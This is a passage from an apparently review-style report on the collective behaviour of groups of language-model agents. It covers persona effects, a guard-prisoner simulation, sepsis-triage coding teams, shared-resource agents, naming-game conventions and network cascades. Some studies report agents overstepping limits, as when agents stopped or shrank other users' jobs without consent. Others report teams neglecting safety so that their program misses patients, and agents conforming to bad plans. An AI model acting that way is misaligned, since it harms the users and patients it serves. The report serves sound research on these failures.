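Without a harsh persona, the GPT-4o and Grok teams almost never disagreed. The same pattern appears when researchers vary the circumstances instead of the personality. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) simulated group conversations in 96 settings, which combined four goals (generating ideas, choosing, negotiating and carrying out a plan), four team sizes from three to nine, similar or mixed expertise, and three simulation programs. GPT-4.1 generated all the agents, and GPT-5 classified what they said.

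The goal made the clearest difference. For example, teams carrying out a plan talked more about timing and technical coordination, and teams making a decision divided up the work more. Some of this is almost automatic, since a group organising a fair has to talk about schedules. More surprisingly, negotiation goals did not noticeably increase disagreement or tension. The agents gave information, made suggestions and agreed, even when the scenario gave them reason to disagree. *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported conformity in small groups of agents with easy-going or overconfident personas.

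The effect of team size depended on the software. In one program, larger teams reached consensus more often, but a single process generated every member's lines. In Sotopia, where separate agents take turns, the measures went up and down as teams grew. Anyone using these programs to study how size affects human groups would get a different answer from each.

Vijjini and colleagues found that the mix of expertise had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that composition doesn't matter, because they used a very strict threshold (p ≤ .0005) and ran only three scenarios per setting in two of the programs. They also varied what the agents knew about, not how agreeable they were.

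If all the agents tend to agree with each other, comparing their personas would not reveal that tendency. But when ten such agents share a budget and one proposes a bad plan, the other nine will probably accept it.

### Guards and prisoners

A role can introduce a conflict that the persona doesn't mention. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025) ran 2,400 conversations between a guard and a prisoner, based on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment. The guard had to keep order, while the prisoner wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Guards were abusive, respectful or "blank" (no stated personality), and prisoners were rebellious, peaceful or blank. Two of the six models confused the roles so often, with some guards asking to be released, that the researchers dropped them, leaving 1,600 conversations.

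The prisoner's goal had the largest effect on persuasion. *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article from FBK, the research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that a request for yard time was 35 times more likely to succeed than an escape. That must refer to odds, because guards running on one of the models granted yard time about half the time and allowed escape 5% of the time. The figure also leaves out prisoners who never tried. In the first version of the study, by Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), 91% of the prisoners running on Llama 3 whose goal was to escape never brought it up. The goal therefore affected both whether the prisoner tried and whether the guard agreed.

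The first version also gives results for each pair of personalities. The table compares them with a pair in which both were blank.

| Guard | Prisoner | Odds that the prisoner succeeds | Share of toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | Peaceful | 3.1 times as high | 10 points lower |
| Respectful | Rebellious | 1.9 times as high | 2 points lower |
| Abusive | Peaceful | 0.24 times as high | 28 points higher |
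| Abusive | Rebellious | 0.22 times as high | 36 points higher |

The toxicity column adds together the separate estimates for guard and prisoner because the data can't show how much each agent contributed to the difference from the blank pair. Campedelli and colleagues report that an abusive guard raised toxicity by 25 points compared with a blank one and that a respectful guard lowered it by 12. But blank guards met only blank prisoners, so adding ten points to both guard estimates and subtracting ten from both prisoner estimates would fit the data equally well. The experiment does show that changing the guard from respectful to abusive added about 38 points and changing the prisoner from peaceful to rebellious added about 8. The goal changed toxicity by less than 2 points.

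A guard instructed to be abusive is unsurprisingly abusive, since the persona names the behaviour that the classifier measures. The toxic messages from pairs with blank personas are more informative, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that the roles alone are enough to produce them. To show that the hierarchy is responsible, they would need to compare these pairs with two equals arguing over a similar request. The models' training data also includes many texts about prisons, and about the Stanford prison experiment in particular, so the toxicity may come from the setting rather than from the difference in power.

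They also tested whether toxicity in one agent's message predicted toxicity in the other's next message, and found no general pattern. In each scenario, at most 25% of conversations gave a significant result, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. With no more than ten messages per agent, the test could detect only strong reactions, so these guards may have had weaker reactions to their prisoners that it missed.

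### When safety is nobody's job

In other experiments, the agents have no personality, and the researchers change only how the work is organised. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model on the same job, for each of five Claude models. In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

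No program could meet both the detection target and the cost target. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100, or $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and the experiment recorded their choice.

In each team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't talk to each other. Compared with a single agent's program, the share of cases caught by the team's program fell by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, by about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and by 5 or less for the two weaker ones. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest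 gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted these gaps by testing each model alone, or even in one team task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when each bystander leaves it to others to help. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced this difference to 4 points.

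The adjustment suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove it, because testing was not randomly assigned across teams. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models.

The changes that Srinivasan and colleagues made to the teams are stronger evidence, because there they controlled the cause:

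- Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points.
- Having the manager write a safety specification for everyone raised it by 15.
- Doing both raised it by 32, and only this combination reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.
- Reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little.

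Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either. This fits the comparison with bystanders, since people tend to leave a shared duty to others. But unlike the single agent, each programmer had a narrow assignment, and as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained to follow instructions should stay within its assignment. Giving all nine agents the whole job would show how much of the gap comes from the size of the team and how much from dividing the work.

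### When every user has an agent

The members of those teams had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same resource, much like the ten agents and their budget. They compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody. The table shows results for two Claude models when team members could message each other.

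| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

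In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

In the computing-budget experiment, most agents in large teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. The average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 for the GPT model. This looks more like the bystander effect than the sepsis results do, because the agents' jobs did not become narrower as the group grew. But the larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

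A team lead with no jobs of its own helped here at every size. It did not help the personal assistants, whose problem was timing. The user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes unchanged, 46% honoured the request. The figure was 47% when they put a lead in charge of ordering, and 73% when they blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

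In the clinic, the agents were mostly too reluctant to move routine appointments. Letting them send messages didn't help most models, and Opus 5 did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers said raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95%, above the coordinator's. All three failures look like poor coordination from outside, but each needed a different fix.

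The base model also mattered. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. The episodes in which this happened usually ended with more valuable work finished than other episodes of the same scenario, so behaviour that would be scored as uncooperative in an individual agent can go with a better result for the group.

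### What a designed task can establish

If a team catches more sepsis cases with a safety lead than without one, and nothing else differs, the lead caused the increase, at least for those models and that task. Field data on deployed agents rarely allow such a direct comparison.

It is harder to establish which feature of a task matters. Keluskar and colleagues compared coding with research, but those tasks differ in subject and team size as well as in the form of the output. More runs wouldn't separate these differences, because the study in effect has only one example of each kind of task. To test buffering, they could keep the research task and have software reject any proposal that doesn't fill in a fixed set of fields. If the format protects the outcome, the disagreeable persona should do less damage.

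Short tasks also limit what can go wrong, because a tendency that builds up slowly would not have time to show. The prison conversations end after 19 messages, and the coding teams stop after five rounds.

A designed task can also test forecasts, if it is simple enough. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents with the same information chose option A, option B or waiting, and the researchers counted the jobs that each group completed. When the agents saw a record of an earlier success, groups running on one of the models chose A unanimously in all 24 cases. The agents had no personas, and none was selfish.

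In an invented example, option A has room for six agents and option B for three. If all nine agents choose A, six finish. If each independently chooses A with probability two-thirds and B otherwise, an average of 7.9 finish.

The researchers then estimated how often agents chose each option in eleven batches of runs. They used those probabilities to predict the jobs completed in a twelfth batch, assuming that the agents chose independently. The prediction accounted for the average loss because the agents were all responding to the same information and not to each other's latest choices. An interactionist theory needs this kind of test, although here the probabilities came from other groups rather than from agents tested alone.

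## Coordination games in which individual preferences and group outcomes diverge

The groups that underused their resources were fairly easy to predict because their members did not respond to one another's latest choices. Agents in a coordination game do respond, because each gains by matching its partner's choice and has to guess that choice from what earlier partners did. Researchers have used such games to make a harder kind of forecast, predicting what a population of copies of a model will do from how a single copy responds.

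### The naming game

Most of this work uses the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 to study how a population without a leader comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted it to language models. Their version runs as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24.
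2. Each agent chooses one letter from a list of ten, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees what the other chose and stores the result in its memory, which holds its last five interactions.
5. The program picks another pair.

The agents start with empty memories. Their prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a larger group, so nothing rewards them for agreeing as a population. Yet groups running on each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, even when Flint Ashery and colleagues raised the number of agents to 200 or the number of letters to 26.

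### Neutral agents, biased groups

Some letters won much more often than others, although all ten had the same payoff and so each should have won about a tenth of the time. The letters that won most often differed between models.

Groups sometimes settle on a letter because their members preferred it from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most of them picked A before they had any memory, and their groups always settled on A. But with a list of ten letters that left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 spread their first choices about evenly, and their groups still settled on some letters more often than others. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' initial preferences would predict.

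To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable preference in its first choice, but their groups favoured M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction and 48.7% in its second, both consistent with an even split, but 56.3% in its third.

The table shows where the difference came from. Each row is a type of history, and the columns give the probability that the agent copies the letter its last partner used. An unbiased agent would have the same number in both columns.

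| First two interactions | Copies the last partner if the letter was M | Copies the last partner if the letter was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, switched letters, mismatch again | .848 | .451 |
| Mismatch, then match | 1.000 | .996 |
| Match, then mismatch | .936 | .841 |
| Two matches | .999 | .989 |

Nearly four-fifths of the tilt towards M comes from the top row. An agent that has failed with both letters usually returns to M if its last partner played M, but returns to Q less than half the time if its last partner played Q. Once M is slightly more common, agents meet it more often in successful interactions, which makes it even more common.

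Every number in the table describes a single agent with a particular history, so the asymmetry is a property of individual agents. It lies in how an agent's choice depends on its history, so a test with an empty memory can't reveal it. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, which holds if the test is only an agent's first choice.

Even an agent's first choice depends on the task in the prompt. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared the answers of 16 models when they only had to pick an option and when they tried to match another player. A model's most common answer often differed between the two tasks. A developer who wants to know an agent's initial preference therefore has to measure it inside the game.

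### Whether the models already know the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may be reproducing what they have read about such games. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a choice after a success, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the software makes agents keep the last word that matched and discard others, which would by design make later matches on that word more likely.

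In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the update rule as a standard part of the naming game. They answer the main objection by pointing out that the models had described a game between two players. When they asked several models whether the opponent was one player or a population, every answer was one player. The advice to repeat a successful choice works for two players, but in a population it would prevent consensus, because different pairs would succeed with different letters and stick to them.

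The table supports this part of the reply. After one match and one mismatch, Llama 3.1 usually dropped the letter that had worked and copied its latest partner's letter. The reply's other argument is that a few agents that always play another letter can overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the models were following a script. This argument is weaker, since a player who understood the game perfectly would also switch after meeting enough partners who used the other letter.

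Memorised knowledge could explain why the agents try to match each other, but it is a poor explanation of why M beats Q or why the favourites differ between models. Anagnou and Salge (2026) also point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that the experimenters rewarded matching. Such rewards are known to produce conventions, so the experiments don't show which conventions models would form without a reward.

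For a forecaster, the cause of a response matters less than its size, which anyone can measure, but the cause becomes important when the task changes. An agent that matches its partner because it recognises a textbook game may behave differently in a task with the same incentives but an unfamiliar description.

### Measuring the response to every possible memory

The same group, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then measured these responses in full in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, and replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", that earlier research had linked to social bias in language models. The words don't refer to anything in the game, so a group that settles on "his" is not expressing a view about men or women.

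With two words, an interaction can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each choose one of two. There are therefore 4 possible histories after one interaction, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. Adding the empty memory gives

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible memories. Flint and colleagues turned each one into a prompt and recorded how likely the model was to answer with each word. They did not need to sample thousands of answers, because they could take the model's own scores for the two words and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1.

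The result is a memory-dependent policy, which lists the probability of each word for every memory an agent could have. To simulate a group, the program looks up each agent's memory and draws a word using the listed probabilities. This is fast enough to simulate groups far too large to run with live models. The memory keeps the last five interactions whether or not they succeeded, so Barrie and Törnberg's point about discarded words does not apply.

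The study's preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), describes two checks against live models. For Phi-4 and the word pair "his"/"her", with a memory of three interactions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers for each of the 64 full memories. Four of the 64 differed from the list at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers also ran live groups of various sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results were close to the simulations. Each live result comes from 20 or 50 runs, so its standard error is up to 11 percentage points for 20 runs and up to 7 for 50.

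### Amplification, induction and reversal

Flint and colleagues found three relations between what agents choose first and what their groups settle on. Groups of 24 agents running on GPT-4o or Llama showed all three:

| Relation | Word pair | First choice with an empty memory | What groups favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | American, Mexican | leans towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
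| Induction | White, African | even | "African" |
| Reversal | straight, gay | leans towards "straight" | "gay" |

The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. Induction and reversal require agents whose preference changes with what they remember.

First choices also predicted differences between models poorly. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical tendencies before interacting, but groups of Qwen or Phi-4 agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents converged on "his".

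Group size can change which word a group settles on. Llama's reversal on "straight" and "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so a pilot with five agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups. More often, size changes how reliably groups settle on the word they collectively favour. With GPT-4o, which has no initial preference between "White" and "African", groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000.

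Coordination can also depend on group size. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model scored 0.13 above a game-theoretic benchmark in two-player coordination games but 0.12 below it in the team versions, though each team game had only eight or nine runs.

### A worked example

A simplified case shows how neutral agents can produce a biased group. Suppose an agent remembers only the word its last partner used. If that word was A, the agent uses A with probability .95. If it was B, the agent uses B with probability .80 and A otherwise. These probabilities are close to those of Llama 3.1 in its third interaction, when it copied its last partner with an average probability of .95 for M and .82 for Q.

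Let x be the share of agents using A in one round. A randomly chosen partner uses A with probability x, so the share in the next round is

x′ = .95x + .20(1 − x) = .20 + .75x.

If first choices are evenly split, x starts at .5 and rises to .575, .631, .673 and .705 over the next four rounds. It stops changing when x = .20 + .75x, which gives x = .8. The distance to .8 shrinks by a quarter each round, so after ten rounds the share is about .78.

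A forecast based on first preferences would have been 50% A. In this example, first preferences don't affect where the group ends up. Even if 70% of the agents had started with B, the group would still have moved to 80% A. The two probabilities, .95 and .80, are enough to predict the outcome.

This calculation is a simple mean-field theory. It replaces each agent's particular partners with the average partner in the group. It leaves out chance, so it describes very large groups better than small ones.

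The example simplifies the real game in an important way, because its agents always keep some chance of using either word and so the group never fully agrees. After five matches in a row with the same word, a model is usually almost certain to use that word again. A group of models can therefore settle completely on either word, and where it starts can matter.

### Why large groups become predictable

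The mean-field theory of Flint and colleagues follows all 1,365 memories at once. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Its rate of change is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, which comes directly from the policy. The product xᵢxⱼ is the probability of such a meeting when pairs form at random. The sum counts the agents that arrive at memory k, and −xₖ subtracts those that held it before their latest interaction.

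The equation contains no randomness, and every group starts with empty memories. An extremely large group therefore follows the same path every time and settles on the same word. Smaller groups stray from this path by chance, sometimes far enough to settle on the other word.

The steep agents from the beginning of the report, which followed the previous round's majority 90% of the time, show how size suppresses chance. Because they began with a fair coin toss, luck decided which way the group went, however large it was. Suppose instead that each agent cooperates in the first round with probability .52. The chance that the first majority is cooperative, which decides the rest, now depends on size:

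| Agents | Chance that the group settles on cooperation |
|---|---|
| 25 | 58% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% |

The tilt stays at two percentage points, while the typical chance deviation falls from ten points with 25 agents to half a point with 10,001. Except in the special case of perfectly balanced agents, a large group is almost always easier to predict than a small one.

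If the tilt is half as big, the group has to be four times as large to outweigh chance to the same degree. This helps explain why the group size at which outcomes become certain varies so much. Two agents were enough with Llama and the words "short" and "tall", while chance still mattered in groups of around 10,000 with Qwen and the words "Black" and "White". As with Q and M, the tilt in these cases can come from later responses as well as the first choice.

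Flint and colleagues also used the equation to test whether a consensus would last. They started from full agreement on a word, changed a few agents' memories slightly, and calculated whether the disturbance died out or grew. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both words were stable or only the favoured one was. When both are stable, a group that already uses the less favoured word may keep it, but a large group that starts with empty memories never settles on it, because that starting point lies in the favoured word's basin of attraction, the set of conditions that lead to it.

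When large Llama groups choose between "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, so the group keeps using both words. One would not expect this from the agents' first preferences alone.

Anagnou and Salge define a norm as one of several outcomes that similar groups could have reached, like driving on the left or the right. Above the threshold, repeated runs all end with the same word, so they conclude that the result is no longer a norm. It is also easier to forecast, because it no longer depends on luck.

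### Who meets whom

The mean-field equation assumes that any agent can interact with any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) applies the same policies to 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks, where each agent can interact only with its neighbours. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus on every network. In 40 of those, the same word won most runs on every network.

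Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" also switched between the two setups. Since the reversal grew stronger as the number of agents increased, it can't be due to chance in small groups.

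A network could also create agreement among Llama agents. Agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at four but replaced them before every interaction, consensus disappeared again. Agents that keep meeting the same neighbours build up similar memories. The equation does not account for this because it assumes each partner is drawn anew from the whole population.

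In the formal model of Ferrarotti and colleagues, the policy corresponds to each agent's own function and the network to the exchange function. The policy was usually enough to identify the winning word, but in a few cases a forecaster needed both. (These simulations give an agent the same policy however many neighbours it has, although real agents may respond differently when they have more contacts.)

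When agents have fixed neighbours, frequent agreement between pairs can also be a misleading sign of group consensus. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran live groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours and ten letters to choose from. In networks with tight clusters, pairs matched in about 90% of their final interactions, but the group still used several letters because each cluster had settled on its own.

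More letters stayed in use when agents had longer memories. In the less clustered networks, pairs matched 99.6% of the time at the end when agents remembered two interactions, but 85.2% when they remembered ten. The longer memory still included interactions with partners who had since changed their letter. A developer who gives agents more memory to improve their coordination could make it worse.

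### More words and less uniform groups

Listing every possible memory is practical only in very small games. With ten words, each interaction has 100 possible outcomes, so five interactions give ten billion histories. Even with two words, extending the memory from five interactions to ten increases the list from 1,365 entries to about 1.4 million. For larger games, a forecaster needs a simpler rule that approximates the policy.

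Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested two such rules on the choices of their agents. Under the first, which game theorists call fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter that its recent partners used most. Under the second, it chooses the letter that has earned it the most points per use. Both rules predicted choices far better than guessing, even while many letters were still in use, and fictitious play gave more accurate probabilities. But a simulation built on fictitious play could still settle on a different letter from the agents, because the collective bias in the Q and M game came from small departures from even-handed copying, which a rule like fictitious play leaves out.

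A still shorter summary uses just two numbers. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a speaker proposes a word to a listener that keeps a list of words, and the listener answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents keep only that word. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is new. Let π be the probability of a yes when the word is already on the list and φ the probability when it is not. For two competing words, a mean-field calculation predicts that the population moves towards agreement if

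3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

A perfectly accurate listener has π = 1 and φ = 0, which gives 2. De Nobili and colleagues measured these rates in groups of 150 agents running on three small models at different temperatures. The condition fits one of the models, Phi-3, poorly. At the lowest temperature, its rates were about .75 and 0, which gives 1.25, yet the group still had about seven words after 90,000 interactions. At the highest temperature, they were about .30 and .04, which gives −.18, yet the agents had roughly one word each within about 10,000 interactions. The theory covers only two words, whereas agents at the lowest temperature had accumulated more than 30 each.

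The evidence from the full policies also has limits. All agents in a group ran on the same model, and Flint and colleagues leave mixed groups to later work. Groups of thousands were only simulated, so nobody has compared those predictions with thousands of live agents. The prompt also made the models answer before giving reasons. An agent that reasons first could respond differently, and its probabilities would be harder to measure because they would depend on the reasoning it wrote. In a more conversational version, where agents briefly justified their choices, neutral agents still produced biased groups and the bias still grew with group size. Flint and colleagues have not established whether reversals occur in that version.

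The shared budget would be harder to treat this way than the naming game. Even if the ten agents could make only a small or a large withdrawal, and each saw what all the others did, one round would have 1,024 possible outcomes. A developer could assume that an agent responds only to its own last withdrawal and the number of others that took a large one. That leaves 20 cases to measure, but the developer would have to check that agents with the same last round but different earlier histories behave alike.

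## Predicting cascades on networks from the measured responses of one agent

An agent in the naming game meets one partner at a time. On a social platform, an agent can see the actions of several contacts at once, and some agents have many more contacts than others. To predict whether a post will spread, a forecaster needs to know how many of an agent's contacts must share it before the agent shares it too. Sociologists have asked the same question about people since the 1970s.

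### Thresholds in people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Suppose that in a crowd of 100 people, one has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first rioter brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so an observer who knew only the averages could hardly tell the two crowds apart.

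Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, modelled networks in which people react only to their neighbours, each person acting once a certain fraction of their neighbours has acted. In such a network, a small shock occasionally sets off a very large cascade.

When thresholds are exact, one missing threshold can stop a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact make-up of the group, and therefore more predictable. In the example, someone with a threshold of 2 who occasionally joined after seeing one rioter could restart the cascade. Language-model agents usually have some of this randomness.

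People's thresholds are hard to measure. If someone joins a riot after five friends have joined, researchers can't repeat the situation to find out whether four would have been enough. Outside small experiments, they have to infer thresholds from records of who did what and when. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, cite mixed evidence from such records. Skype users' thresholds, as fractions of their contacts, seem not to depend on how many contacts they have. On Twitter, by contrast, a single message has a smaller chance of being passed on by people with many connections, since it competes with more messages for their attention. With a language-model agent, a researcher can ask whether it would share a message that five contacts have shared, then ask the same about four, and repeat each question hundreds of times.

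### Following the majority in a large group

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured such a response in groups where every agent sees everyone else. The agents chose between two meaningless options, such as the letters "k" and "z", and half the group started with each. The program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt asked them to agree.

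Let m be the lead of the first option as a share of the group, so that m = .2 when 60% of agents support it. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, describes how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side 69% of the time if β is 2 and 55% of the time if β is 0.5. When the majority's lead, m, is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the lead becomes about βm once all the agents have updated. It grows if β is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if β is below 1.

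For most models, β fell as the group grew. Full agreement in a reasonable time requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β fell below this level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities at every size tested, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. GPT-4o's β fell as size increased, but not when Itkin added the totals for each side to the prompt. Itkin concludes that the limit lies in reading a majority off a long list. However, in one of Itkin's controls, GPT-4o could say which option was more common equally well at every list length, which complicates this conclusion. De Marzo and colleagues had also found no major decline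 in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o can apparently count a long list but doesn't do so reliably when asked which side to support.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo considers one measured number enough to predict how a whole group running on a given model will behave. That works when the options are meaningless letters, but the formula needs a second number when they mean something. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They replaced βm with β(m + h), where h is the model's own leaning on the topic. In terms of the person-situation debate, h is a disposition and β is the strength of the response to the situation.

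Such a group can settle wherever m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With β = 2 and h = .1, one solution is m = −.93, so a group that starts almost unanimous for the opinion its members lean against stays that way, with about 97% supporting it. With h = .4 that solution doesn't exist, and the group moves to the opinion its members prefer. To test the theory, the researchers used 20 pairs of opinions per model and started groups close to unanimity for the opinion their members leaned against. The calculated boundary between the two cases correctly separated the groups that stayed from those that moved.

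### One agent in 10,000 situations

In those groups, every agent sees the same number of others. Baumann and Starnini built three networks of 1,000 agents in which the number of contacts varied from agent to agent. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had an average of about six, but most of its agents had three to five contacts while a few hubs had far more, up to 155.

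The agents decided whether to share one of four posts: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" or "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". A cascade began with randomly chosen agents, the seeds, that had already shared the post. The program prompted an agent to decide whenever more of its contacts had shared the post. An agent that declined could still share later, but an agent could not undo a share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

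Baumann and Starnini define f(m, k) as the probability that an agent shares in a single decision when m of its k contacts have shared. (Here m is a number of contacts, not the lead of one option.) To measure it, they gave the model the same prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k. They used 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which came to about 10,000 combinations and about two million queries per post.

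An agent's decision to share a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. With 2 out of 10 contacts sharing, the agent shared at most 1% of the time, but with 20 out of 100, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The table shows the fraction at which the agent was as likely to share as not, with ranges covering the four posts. The last column multiplies this fraction by the number of contacts to give the number sharing.

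| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | .28–.34 | about 6–7 |
| 50 | .18–.29 | about 9–15 |
| 152 | .08–.12 | about 12–18 |

Neither the fraction nor the number stays constant, so the agents follow neither of the simple rules that threshold models usually assume.

Baumann and Starnini consider this consistent with the weaker majority-following in larger groups, but the two effects look different. A falling β pulls every probability towards 50% and leaves the midpoint at an even split, so it can't produce a 94% chance of sharing when only a fifth of the contacts have shared. The prompt in the cascade experiment also stated the totals, and stating them had removed the effect of group size for GPT-4o. A more likely explanation is the instruction to act as a user who "tries to maximize engagement", since such an agent might treat 20 supporters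 as better evidence of a popular post than two. Running the measurement without the instruction would test this.

The post mattered most to agents with few contacts. The table gives the probability of sharing after one contact has shared.

| Post | One of two contacts | One of three contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | .82 |
| Defund the police | .69 | .23 |
| Limit migration | .41 | .20 |
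| Stop migration | .04 | .02 |

### From one decision to a whole network

An agent that ends up with three sharing contacts may have had three chances to share, after the first, the second and the third. The probability that it has shared by then is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

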